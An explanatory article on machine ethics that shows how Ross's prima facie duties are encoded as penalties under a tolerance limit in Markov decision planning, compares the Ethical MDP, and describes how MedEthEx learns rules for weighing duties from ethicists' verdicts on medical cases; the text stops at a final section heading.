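# Encoding Ross's prima facie duties as penalties with a tolerance limit in Markov decision planning

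## Ross's duties and planning under a moral constraint

A prima facie duty is a moral reason for or against an act, such as having made a promise, that other reasons can outweigh. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) introduced the idea in 1930, in a theory that people have several basic duties, that these can conflict, and that none of them is absolute. In 2020 and 2021, Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, turned the idea into a constraint on automated planning. Their planner looks for the best way to carry out a task, such as driving across a city. Each duty it neglects adds a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a limit that the developer sets.

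### Prima facie duties and the duty proper

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) contrasted his theory with two simpler ones. Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, must never be broken to fulfil duties like relieving distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible.

Ross's test case is a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, when missing the appointment would allow the person who promised to prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Ross thought they should break the promise, which Kant's view rules out. Moore and Rashdall would reach the same verdict as Ross because helping does more good, but Ross rejected that explanation. Suppose that keeping a promise would bring 1,000 units of good to one person, and breaking it would bring 1,001 units to somebody else. If only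 the amount of good mattered, the one extra unit would be enough to justify breaking the promise. Ross did not believe that people think this way about promises, and he thought the difference would have to be much larger. On his view, a promise matters apart from the good that keeping it does, and the person should help the accident victims because doing so is, in the circumstances, "more of a duty".

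Both the promise and the victims' distress give rise to a prima facie duty. The *duty proper* is what one ought to do after weighing all the prima facie duties in the situation. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty" because it names something that is not strictly a duty but tends to be one, and because the Latin, "at first sight", suggests an appearance that may vanish on a closer look, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. The friend still has a claim after the accident happens. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise will still feel compunction, though not shame, and owes the other person some amends.

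He listed seven kinds of prima facie duty:

- Fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise to tell the truth that Ross saw in entering a conversation.
- Reparation: making good a wrong one has done.
- Gratitude: returning the services that others have done for one.
- Justice: preventing or correcting a distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit.
- Beneficence: making other people better off in virtue, intelligence or pleasure.
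- Self-improvement: making oneself better in virtue or intelligence.
- Non-maleficence: not injuring others.

Ross did not claim that the list was complete or final, and he shortened it a few pages later. He argued that justice and self-improvement are both part of producing as much good as possible, so they belong under beneficence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) and David McNaughton's essay *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* both count five basic duties after these reductions. Ross kept non-maleficence on the list because he thought it was distinct from beneficence and more binding, since few people would think it right to kill one person to save another.

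An act can be prima facie right in some respects and prima facie wrong in others. The agent's duty proper is the available act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Ross gave no formula for calculating this balance, and he denied that any general rule fixes the comparative *stringency* of the duties, his word for how strongly each one binds in a given case.

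### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The planning half starts from the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a mathematical model of choice over time when the results of actions are uncertain. For example, a robot might have to carry a parcel from a hospital's post room to the laboratory, either through a ward or around by the yard.

The *states* are the situations the robot can be in. The six here are the post room, the ward with its patients asleep, the ward with its patients awake, the yard, the goods lift and the laboratory. The *actions* are the things the robot can do. In the post room it can choose the ward or the yard, and after that its only action is to continue. The *transition probabilities*, $T(s,a,s')$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A robot that chooses the ward finds the patients asleep with probability 0.3 and awake with probability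 0.7. It reaches the laboratory in one step from the ward, but from the yard it must first take the lift.

"Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything in the past that makes a difference to the future. Ross's duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude all rest on earlier actions, so a planner can take account of a promise, for example, only if the model records that someone made it.

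The *reward* is the number the robot collects at each step, here 10 for reaching the laboratory and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step later is worth nine tenths as much. David Poole and Alan Mackworth suggest in the textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* that one can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the agent keeps going for another step.

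A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *expected discounted value* of a policy is the reward that it collects on average from a given state onwards, after discounting. For a policy that names one action per state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\big[R(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The value is the average, over the possible next states, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from there. On the route through the ward, the reward of 10 comes on the second step and is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. On the route through the yard, it comes on the third step and is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. The best policy therefore goes through the ward, whether or not anyone there is asleep.

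### Two reasons to keep ethics out of the reward

One fix is to penalize the robot for disturbing people by subtracting some number $c$ from the reward whenever it enters the ward while the patients are asleep. The ward route is then worth $9 - 0.3c$. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein gave two reasons against this kind of fix in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021).

One is that they have unpredictable effects, because a small change to the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. When $c$ rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the value of the ward route falls only from 8.13 to 8.07, but the robot goes from always taking it to never taking it. The switching point is easy to find with two routes but much harder to predict with thousands of states. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analysed such jumps mathematically with the training of language models in mind, though the analysis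 applies to discounted MDPs in general. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the value of an action under the best policy changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Values therefore change smoothly, and a tiny change can flip the choice of action only where two actions are tied or nearly tied. Xu also proved that a bonus for randomness in the policy removes the jumps, with some loss of performance.

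The other reason is that a single reward combines things with no common measure. The number $c$ has to convert disturbed patients into deliveries. Setting it at 3 means judging that disturbing the ward is as bad as three tenths of a delivery is good, and a developer who merely adjusts $c$ until the robot behaves will make that judgement without noticing. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a home care robot that earns reward for getting through medication, a shower and breakfast quickly. But breakfast usually follows the shower, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person is allowed to linger over her coffee. A reward for speed is easy to write, but one that balances speed against all these obligations and permissions is very hard to write, so the paper also keeps the robot's mission separate from its norms.

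### A model, a context and a principle

Svegliato and his colleagues separate the two by dividing the system into three parts, a design that Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), had already set out in two pages. The *decision-making model* describes the task and has no moral content. For the robot it is the MDP above, with the original reward. The *ethical context* holds the information that a moral assessment needs, for instance a list of duties. The *moral principle*, $\rho$, takes a policy and returns one of two verdicts, moral or immoral. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest value among those that pass:

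$$\text{maximise } V^{\pi} \text{ over all policies } \pi, \text{ subject to } \rho(\pi)$$

An *ethically compliant autonomous system* is the combination of the three.

The principle applies to a whole policy, whereas some earlier designs used an "ethical governor", a module that requires, permits or forbids each action as it comes up. Svegliato and colleagues call such modules myopic because they consider only the immediate step. For example, the robot's choice of the ward is harmless in itself, and the harm depends on what it finds there.

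Developers can change the moral theory without changing the task model. In the version for divine command theory, on which right and wrong depend on a deity's commands, a policy passes only if it has no chance of entering a forbidden state. In the version for virtue ethics, a policy passes only if every action matches one that a moral exemplar took in the same state. If no policy passes, the system is *unrealizable*, and the developer has to reconsider the task model or the ethical context.

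### The prima facie duties constraint

For prima facie duties the ethical context has three components. $\Delta$ is the set of duties. The *penalty function*, $\phi(\delta,s)$, gives the penalty for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$. The *tolerance*, $\tau$, is the largest expected total penalty that a policy may incur. The moral principle is

$$\sum_{s}d(s)\,J^{\pi}(s)\le\tau$$

where $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $J^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total penalty from $s$ onwards:

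$$J^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\Big[\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')+J^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties that the robot neglects in state $s'$. The equation has the same form as the one for value, but with penalties in place of rewards and no discount factor $\gamma$. On each step the robot moves to a new state, incurs a penalty for every duty it neglects there, and continues. As written, the equation penalizes a duty neglected late as much as one neglected early, although the constraint in the linear program used for the actual computation does discount later penalties.

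The delivery robot in this example has two duties. The first is to be quiet, which is a case of non-maleficence. The robot neglects it when it is in the ward while the patients are asleep, and the penalty is 4. The second is to be punctual, which is a case of fidelity because the hospital has promised to deliver the laboratory's parcels within two steps. The robot neglects it when it is in the yard, where it can no longer deliver on time, and the penalty is 1.

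| Route | Task value | Duty neglected | Expected total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 9 | Quiet, with probability 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Yard | 8.1 | Punctuality, with certainty | 1 |

With a tolerance of 1, only the yard route passes, and the robot gives up 0.9 of task value to take it. With a tolerance of 0.5, neither route passes, so the system is unrealizable.

The tolerance limit only partly answers the two complaints about rewards. A small change in a penalty can still change the robot's route. If the penalty for disturbing the ward were 3.3 instead of 4, the ward route's expected penalty would be 0.99, and the robot would switch to it. However, the developer now has a guarantee that, if the model is right, the expected total penalty of the chosen policy will not exceed $\tau$, however large the task reward. Nobody has to measure the harm of disturbing a patient against the value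 of deliveries, but the duties still share a scale with each other. Setting the penalties at 4 and 1 means treating a disturbance to the ward as four times as bad as a late parcel, and somebody has to defend that ratio.

The scheme keeps three features of Ross's theory. It is plural, because $\Delta$ can contain any number of duties and the formula does not derive them from a single one. It allows duties to conflict, as in the hospital, where each route risks neglecting one. It also makes no duty absolute, since a policy can neglect a duty and still pass if the penalty is within the tolerance. The penalty for a neglected duty stays in the total even when neglecting it was the best thing to do, which faintly resembles Ross's compunction. The developer supplies the list of duties, since the formula does not include Ross's own seven.

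In 2020, Svegliato and colleagues described the framework only as "influenced by" prima facie duties. A year later they called it simplified and warned that encoding a theory in a tractable way may lose some of its nuances. A follow-up, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021), describes the moral principle in such systems as resting "roughly" on an ethical theory. One difference from Ross is in how the choice is made after the duties are weighed. Ross asked which act has the best moral balance, whereas the planner picks the policy that does best at the task among those whose penalties are within the tolerance. If the robot's tolerance is raised to 1.5, both routes pass, so it goes through the ward, even though the yard is the morally better route by the robot's own penalties.

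## Choosing the duties and penalising their neglect

Most of the moral thinking has to happen before the planner runs, because people must decide which duties go into $\Delta$ and how large a penalty the robot incurs for neglecting each one. In 2020, Svegliato and colleagues gave this job to an ethicist, who would work alongside the engineer building the task model. A year later, Svegliato and colleagues described both making these choices and building the task model as the developer's job.

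### Duties for a library and a city

The 2020 paper has a robot that crosses a library under two duties. Quiet Operation requires it not to be too loud, and Personal Space requires it not to come too close to anyone. The 2021 paper has a self-driving car with a duty of smooth operation and a duty of careful operation. Whether the car neglects them depends on its speed and on how many pedestrians are about:

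| Speed | Light pedestrian traffic | Heavy pedestrian traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10 mph under the limit) | Neglects smooth operation | Neglects nothing |
| Normal (at the limit) | Neglects nothing | Neglects careful operation |
| High (10 mph over the limit) | Neglects careful operation | Neglects careful operation |

In either kind of traffic, the car can drive at a speed that neglects neither duty. The two duties therefore never conflict with each other, as keeping a promise and helping accident victims do in Ross's example. They conflict only with the task, which rewards the car for arriving quickly. Driving slowly on a quiet road neglects smooth operation and also wastes time, so the planner has almost no reason to choose it even without a penalty. Nearly all of the duties' effect on the plan therefore comes from careful operation.

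None of these four duties is among Ross's basic seven, but he explained many narrower duties by the basic ones. The duty to obey the law, for example, comes partly from gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly from fidelity, because living there implies a promise to obey, and partly from beneficence, because laws can serve the general good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the duty not to lie arises because a lie injures the person who hears it and breaks the implicit promise to tell the truth. McNaughton's *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* calls such narrower duties derivative.

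Svegliato and his colleagues name their duties without deriving them, but it is easy to suggest where each could come from:

- Quiet Operation: non-maleficence, because noise disturbs people who are reading, and fidelity if the library has promised them quiet.
- Personal Space: non-maleficence, because a robot that comes too close can frighten or hit someone.
- Careful operation: non-maleficence towards pedestrians, and the duty to obey the speed limit, with its own roots in gratitude, fidelity and beneficence.
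- Smooth operation: beneficence towards the passengers and the drivers behind, and fidelity if the operator has promised a prompt journey.

These derivations affect the penalties, because a derivative duty can lapse when its grounds are missing. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* gives the example of the card game Cheat, where lying is part of the game and arguably not wrong. The duty to pay a debt does not lapse in this way, because nobody is in debt without having promised, at least implicitly, to repay. Quiet Operation is more like the duty not to lie. In an empty library the robot's noise disturbs nobody, so the penalty should be zero, but the model can set it to zero only if its states record whether anyone is there.

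Some of the reasons for a duty can also stop applying while others remain. A car that speeds on an empty road still breaks the law but puts fewer people at risk, so the penalty should be lower but not zero. The car's penalties in the 2021 paper can be set this way because they vary with pedestrian traffic.

The developer also has to avoid penalising the same harm twice, as would happen on a noisy trip if the list contained both "be quiet" and "do not injure anyone". Two penalties are right when there are two separate reasons against an act. Ross, for example, thought that the duty to correct an injustice is stronger for people who have taken part in the system that caused it, because they also have a duty of reparation.

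### Charging for the state the robot enters

The formula adds a penalty whenever the robot enters a state in which it neglects a duty, so the state must include the facts that determine whether the robot is neglecting one. The car's road states therefore include its speed and the pedestrian traffic as well as the road.

Penalising neglect this way has two side effects. The robot never incurs a penalty for the state it starts in, because the formula counts only the states it moves to. And when neglect lasts for several steps, $\phi$ acts as a rate per step, so a robot that spends four steps among sleeping patients incurs four times the penalty for one step. If the developer redraws the model with steps half as long, the same visit incurs twice the total penalty unless the developer also halves $\phi$.

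Penalising states also bears on a question on which Ross changed his mind. In 1930, he held that whether people have done their duty depends on the result. Suppose someone has promised to return a book. If they post it carelessly and it arrives, they have done their duty. If they pack it carefully but a postman steals it, they have not, and must send another copy.

By 1939 Ross had accepted an argument by the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard that the duty is to *set oneself* to bring about the result. He explained why in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics*. One of Prichard's examples is a driver coming out of a side road onto a main road. If duty depended only on the facts, the driver would have a duty to slow down only when there was traffic. A driver who slowed down and found the road empty would have to conclude that there had been no duty to slow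 down.

The planner combines elements of both views. The penalty on a single trip depends on the result. The hospital robot incurs 4 if it finds the patients asleep and nothing if it finds them awake. But the moral constraint applies to the average penalty, which the planner calculates in advance, so choosing the ward carries an average penalty of 1.2 whatever the robot then finds. A developer who wants to penalise the choice itself, such as entering a ward without checking, can do so by including the last action in the state.

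### Promises, breaches and amends

The state has to include the past actions that give rise to duties of fidelity, reparation and gratitude. The developer can record these actions as binary flags.

Suppose the hospital robot is in the post room shortly before noon with a parcel for the laboratory, and the emergency department calls for blood. The robot has time for only one delivery before noon. A flag called *promised by noon* is on if the hospital has promised the laboratory its parcel by then. If the flag is on and the parcel has not arrived by noon, the robot has neglected fidelity, which carries a penalty of 2. If the emergency department has not received the blood by noon, the robot has neglected beneficence, which carries a penalty of 6.

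Taking the blood first incurs a penalty of 2 when the flag is on and no penalty when it is off. The robot's location, the time and the parcel are the same in both cases, so without the flag the model would have a single state for them and would have to penalise the trip as a broken promise in both or in neither.

A second flag, *breach not yet made good*, comes on at noon if the robot has broken the promise. In each later state where it is still on, the robot neglects reparation, with a penalty of 1. To switch it off, the robot has to spend a step on amends, perhaps by running an errand for the laboratory, and the task gives no reward for this. If five steps of the shift remain after noon, the penalties are:

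| Trip before noon | After noon | Fidelity | Beneficence | Reparation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | Nothing to make good | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Blood | No amends | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Blood | Late parcel, then amends | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Blood | Amends, then late parcel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a tolerance of 3, the robot must take the blood first and make amends later, though it may deliver the late parcel in between. Without the second flag, each of the three plans that start with the blood would incur a penalty of 2. The planner would then skip the amends, because making them uses up a step that could earn reward.

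This is close to Ross's view that someone who rightly breaks a promise still owes amends. In the example, making amends stops further penalties but does not remove the penalty of 2 for the breach.

Ross's list, however, bases the duty of reparation on "a previous wrongful act", and taking the blood first was not wrong. A few pages later he bases it on injuring others, which could cover a justified breach that harmed the laboratory. The developer should therefore set the flag after any breach, although the penalty might be smaller when the breach was justified. The flag must also record who is owed amends. Ross objected to theories that ignore who receives a benefit, and a favour to the pharmacy does not make up for breaking a promise to the laboratory.

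The example also departs from Ross in how it treats making amends. If the robot will not make amends, taking the blood carries a penalty of 7 and leaving the emergency department to wait carries a penalty of 6, so keeping the promise is penalised less. Ross treated breaking a promise and making up for it as separate acts, each with its own claim to be a duty. The planner assesses a whole policy, so the robot's failure to make amends in the afternoon can count against saving someone in the morning.

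The *promised* flag also has to switch off when the obligation lapses. In another chapter of *Foundations of Ethics*, *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross answered W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who had collected cases in which keeping a promise seemed pointless. In one, a parishioner promises a vicar to send a piano to the parish hall for what turns out to be a concert, which the vicar then cancels. Ross replied that the promise was tacitly conditional on the piano being of some use, so the obligation disappears when that condition fails. Likewise, the robot's flag should switch off without penalty if the laboratory cancels the test for which it wanted the parcel.

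The flag may also need to record the reason for the promise. Suppose one sick musician promises to put a new string on another's violin by five o'clock, but at a quarter to five the violin's owner is dying. Ross agreed that the promise no longer binds, because its point was to let the owner play. But if the first musician had promised the string to replace one he had broken, he would still owe it to the owner's heirs.

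Each flag can double the number of states in the model, so a robot that tracks ten separate promises may need 1,024 times as many.

### Penalties for neglect, no credit for fulfilment

Every penalty is positive, so the total can only rise. A robot that keeps a promise gets the same penalty of zero as one that never made a promise. Ross, by contrast, weighs an act's rightness against its wrongness, so the good an act does counts in its favour.

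For a single choice, a developer can get round this by charging for good that the robot leaves undone. Suppose that an act has $g$ units of prima facie rightness and $w$ units of wrongness, and that the most rightness any available act could have is $G$. The developer charges $w$ for the wrongness and $G-g$ for the shortfall:

$$w+(G-g)=G-(g-w)$$

Since $G$ is the same for every act the robot could choose, the act with the smallest penalty also has the greatest balance.

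This no longer works over a series of choices, because $G$ depends on where the robot goes. Suppose the robot meets one lost visitor each time it uses the main corridor. It helps four visitors out of five, and each failure carries a penalty of 3, so the expected penalty is $0.2\times3=0.6$ per trip. The service corridor is always empty, so its expected penalty is zero. It therefore has the lower penalty, although the robot helps people only in the main corridor. A robot that can choose whether to make promises has a similar incentive never to make any.

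*Processus de décision markoviens éthiques* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Ethical MDP, a planning model from the University of Caen Normandy that records good as well as harm. The developer lists moral values and marks each as positive, negative or neutral. Prudence might be positive and greed negative. Each move between states promotes a value, betrays it or has no bearing on it. The model keeps separate counts of good caused, good undone, harm caused and harm repaired. It selects the policies that do the least harm, then chooses from these the ones that do the most good, and considers the task last.

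Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, illustrated the ranking with three policies. Repairing a harm cancels only a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of it, so that an agent cannot do harm freely and repair it afterwards. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and no discounting, the scores are:

| Policy | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Net harm |
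|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Blue ranks first and red ranks last, although red does the most good. If the model simply subtracted harm from good, the two would tie.

The strict priority for avoiding harm departs from Ross more than the extra counts suggest. If breaking a promise counts as harm and rescuing accident victims counts as good, the model will never break the promise, however many people need rescuing, which is the verdict Ross rejected in Kant.

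The Ethical MDP has its own version of prima facie duties, which avoids this result but does not rank values by importance. Stojanovski and colleagues describe a duty in this version as a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the duty requires there. Choosing any other action in that state is neglect and counts as one unit of harm, which performing the duty later does not undo. In Ross's example, keeping the appointment neglects one duty and helping the victims neglects another. Each option therefore causes one unit of harm, so the two tie and the choice between them depends on the task.

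Stojanovski and colleagues count only the duties an agent neglects, not those it fulfils, on the grounds that minimising neglect amounts to maximising fulfilment. This is true in any one state but not over a whole policy, because the policy also affects how often the agent faces a duty. A robot can minimise neglect by avoiding situations that involve duties, but to maximise fulfilment it could seek them out, for instance by making needless promises in order to keep them.

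They tested the model on the self-driving car and city map from the 2021 paper, with three trips and slightly different duties. The car had to drive at normal or high speed in light pedestrian traffic, and at low speed in heavy traffic. They measured how much task value the car lost, from the start of each trip, compared with a car that had no duties. The light-traffic duty didn't reduce task value on any trip, because the fastest way to drive already satisfied it. The heavy-traffic duty reduced it by 15.47%, 15.98% and 22.46%, and the two duties together reduced it by the same amounts. The car therefore never had to choose between duties in the test, and a car with these duties can break the speed limit on a quiet road without neglecting either of them.

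Because the Ethical MDP minimises harm, it always finds a policy, whereas a tolerance can be too low for any policy to meet. However, unlike the penalty function, it does not let the developer give one duty more weight than another.

### What the numbers commit the developer to

The penalty function allows a different number for every duty in every state. A developer who finds this too much to specify can use fixed weights, which give each duty $\delta$ one constant, $w_\delta$, and multiply it by $v_\delta(s)$, how far the robot violates the duty in state $s$:

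$$\phi(\delta,s)=w_\delta\,v_\delta(s)$$

With fixed weights, the hospital robot might incur a penalty of 0.2 for every decibel above a limit, wherever it is. A state-dependent penalty could be higher per decibel in intensive care than in the canteen.

Only the ratios among the penalties and the tolerance matter. If the developer multiplies them all by the same factor, exactly the same policies satisfy the moral constraint. For example, penalties of 4 and 1 with a tolerance of 1 are equivalent to penalties of 40 and 10 with a tolerance of 10, so one can't tell whether a tolerance of 10 is strict or lenient without knowing the penalties. Nashed and colleagues make a similar point about frameworks that compare how well different people fare, where a tolerance has meaning only relative to the scale on which the model measures their welfare.

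Adding the same amount to every penalty, however, can change which route is morally better. With the hospital robot's original penalties of 4 and 1, the yard route is better. If the developer adds 1 to each penalty, the ward route has an expected penalty of $0.3\times5=1.5$ and the yard route has one of 2, so the ward route becomes better.

The ratio between two penalties also sets how many violations of one duty equal a violation of the other. Suppose the penalty is 3 for disturbing a ward and 1 for delivering a parcel late. Under the constraint, one disturbance then counts the same as three late parcels, and ten disturbances the same as thirty. A one-in-three risk of a disturbance counts the same as one parcel that is certain to be late. With a tolerance of 3, the robot may disturb one ward or deliver three parcels late, and it will choose whichever earns more task reward. Since late parcels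 usually lose reward, the robot will tend to disturb the ward.

The exchange rate stays the same no matter how many times the robot neglects a duty. A developer who thinks a third late parcel to the same laboratory is worse than the first must extend the state with a count of late parcels and raise the penalty as that count grows.

An absolute prohibition is harder to express. In a user study, Svegliato and colleagues asked developers to let the car drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once on average, but never at high speed in heavy traffic. The first requirement translates easily into a penalty of 1 for each case and a tolerance of 1. But even with a penalty of 1,000 for driving at high speed in heavy traffic, a policy that did so with probability 0.001 could stay within the tolerance, although the planner would seldom gain from using up the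 tolerance that way.

It is simpler to forbid the state. Svegliato and colleagues suggest combining ethical frameworks by requiring a policy to pass all of them, to settle conflicts between the people a system affects. A developer could use the same method to forbid some states completely and leave the rest to penalties. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* suggests that some duties may call for this, since perhaps no good end could justify a harm as serious as killing an innocent child.

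### Whose interests the list protects

The list of duties also determines whose interests count, often without anyone deciding this deliberately. Philosophers call the beings whose welfare a decision must consider the *moral community*. Nashed and colleagues point out that a system based on prima facie duties defines its moral community implicitly, through the duties on its list and the rules for when each applies. A duty to tell the truth covers only beings that can communicate. A duty to stay in lane protects the people in the car and other motorists, but on its own it may not reflect the needs of cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers and emergency crews.

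The published lists have similar gaps. The penalty for neglecting careful operation depends on pedestrian traffic, so a cyclist on a road with few pedestrians doesn't change it. Svegliato and colleagues mention wildlife as another possible omission and suggest that the owner's manual should list what a car's ethical framework leaves out.

Nashed and colleagues also describe systems with an explicit moral community. The developer lists the people or other beings concerned and models what is good for each of them, and sometimes how the robot's actions would affect them. This makes it harder to forget someone and can expose hidden assumptions, but it requires much more modelling and computation. Nashed and colleagues want developers to understand the risks of each approach, and do not think an explicit community is always better.

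Making the community explicit leaves open who belongs in it. Nashed and colleagues think developers will often have to rely on people from the communities a system affects, and that learning what those people value requires meeting with them, perhaps with help from social scientists. They doubt that crowdsourcing can replace this, and they consider large online surveys not specific enough to any one application. An example is the Moral Machine, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

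## Learning how duties weigh from ethicists' verdicts: MedEthEx

People are often much surer what someone should do in a particular case than whether disturbing a ward is three or four times as bad as delivering a parcel late. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that learns a general rule for balancing duties from ethicists' verdicts on medical cases.

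Anderson and colleagues accepted most of Ross's theory but thought it needed a procedure for settling conflicts between duties. Without one, they objected, people could do whatever they liked and claim that the duty supporting their choice was the most important. They drew on the philosopher John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, which goes back and forth between principles and verdicts on cases. MedEthEx takes cases on which ethicists agree, finds a principle that fits them, and revises the principle if a later case contradicts it.

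The same three people had already written a program for Ross's own duties, called W.D. after his initials. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) dates W.D. to 2004 and notes that its users had to do the hardest part, scoring how far each possible action satisfied or violated each duty. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), both W.D. and MedEthEx learned from test cases with whole-number scores. MedEthEx also helps with the scoring by asking the user questions about the patient and converting the answers into numbers.

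### A patient refuses treatment

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The worker must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

The duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It takes beneficence, non-maleficence and justice from Ross and adds respect for autonomy, which is not on his list. The dilemma involves all of these except justice.

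A patient's refusal of treatment is *fully autonomous* if it meets three conditions. The patient must understand the illness and what will probably happen without treatment. The decision must not be forced by external constraints, such as a lack of money or pressure from relatives. It must also not be distorted by internal ones, such as pain, an irrational fear or values that are likely to change.

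Each action gets a whole-number score on each duty. The scale runs from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, and a score combines how intense the effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it touches. In this dilemma the scores are:

| Duty | Accepting the refusal | Trying again |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 0, −1 or −2, for no harm, some harm or severe harm that treatment could have prevented | 0, +1 or +2, for preventing it |
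| Beneficence | 0, −1 or −2, for no loss, some loss or a large loss in quality of life | 0, +1 or +2, for the corresponding gain |
| Respect for autonomy | +1 if the refusal is not fully autonomous, +2 if it is | −1 |

Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

### The four training cases

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18. A conference paper they published on MedEthEx the same year uses five, but the four from *An Approach to Computing Ethics* are enough for what follows.

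- **Antibiotic.** A patient with an infection that will probably kill him refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept. The harm is as severe as it could be, but the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.
- **Rumour.** A patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug that would ease some symptoms, because he has heard untrue rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept. The refusal rests on false information, but too little is at stake to justify challenging it.
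- **Chemotherapy.** A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
- **Surgery.** A patient with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery, having resigned himself to life as an outcast. His doctor believes that depression explains the refusal and that surgery could transform his life. The doctor should try again.

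The verdicts came from the project's own ethicist and from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who discuss such decisions in a book on deciding for others.

The program works with *duty differentials*. A duty differential is how much more one action satisfies a duty than the other action does, so it is negative when the action does worse. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores −2 on non-maleficence and trying again scores +2, which gives accepting a differential of −4. For the action that the ethicists preferred, the differentials are:

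| Case | Preferred action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Surgery | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

### From verdicts to a rule

*Inductive logic programming* is a kind of machine learning that looks for a logical rule to fit a set of true and false examples. Here the rule defines when one action *supersedes*, or is ethically preferable to, another. The four verdicts are the true examples. Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the sign of every differential and produces four false examples. The swapped antibiotic case, for instance, has differentials of 4, 4 and −3, and represents the mistaken view that the doctor should challenge the religious patient. The rule must hold for all four verdicts and for none of the swapped cases.

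The rule consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for each differential. An action satisfies the rule if it reaches every minimum in at least one clause. At the lowest possible minimum, −4, a duty has no effect on the result. The program raises the minimums only as far as it must to exclude the false examples.

In the antibiotic case, accepting has the worst possible differentials on non-maleficence and beneficence, so their minimums have to stay at −4 and only the minimum for autonomy can rule cases out. The swapped chemotherapy and surgery cases both have an autonomy differential of 2, so that minimum has to be 3, which only a fully autonomous refusal can reach.

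The rumour case needs a minimum on every duty. Non-maleficence must be at least −1 to exclude the swapped chemotherapy case, and beneficence must be at least −3 to exclude the swapped surgery case. Autonomy must be at least −1 to exclude the other two swapped cases, in which the worker wrongly tries again.

The chemotherapy case has differentials of 2, 2 and −2, and the swapped rumour case has 0, 2 and −2. Trying again is right in the first case and wrong in the second, and the cases differ only in harm, so the clause requires a non-maleficence differential of at least 1. It also requires at least −2 on autonomy, which prevents the worker from challenging the religious patient.

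The surgery case differs from the swapped rumour case only in the benefit at stake, 4 instead of 2, so its clause sets a minimum of 3 for beneficence, again with −2 for autonomy. The complete rule is:

| Clause learned from | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Effect in this dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | at least 3 | Accept a fully autonomous refusal |
| Rumour | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | Accept if there is no harm and no large loss of benefit |
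| Chemotherapy | at least 1 | any | at least −2 | Try again if there is any harm and the refusal is not fully autonomous |
| Surgery | any | at least 3 | at least −2 | Try again if the loss of benefit is large and the refusal is not fully autonomous |

Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or sacrifice a large benefit. The rule contains only minimum differentials, with no numerical weights for autonomy, harm or benefit.

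### How much the program learned

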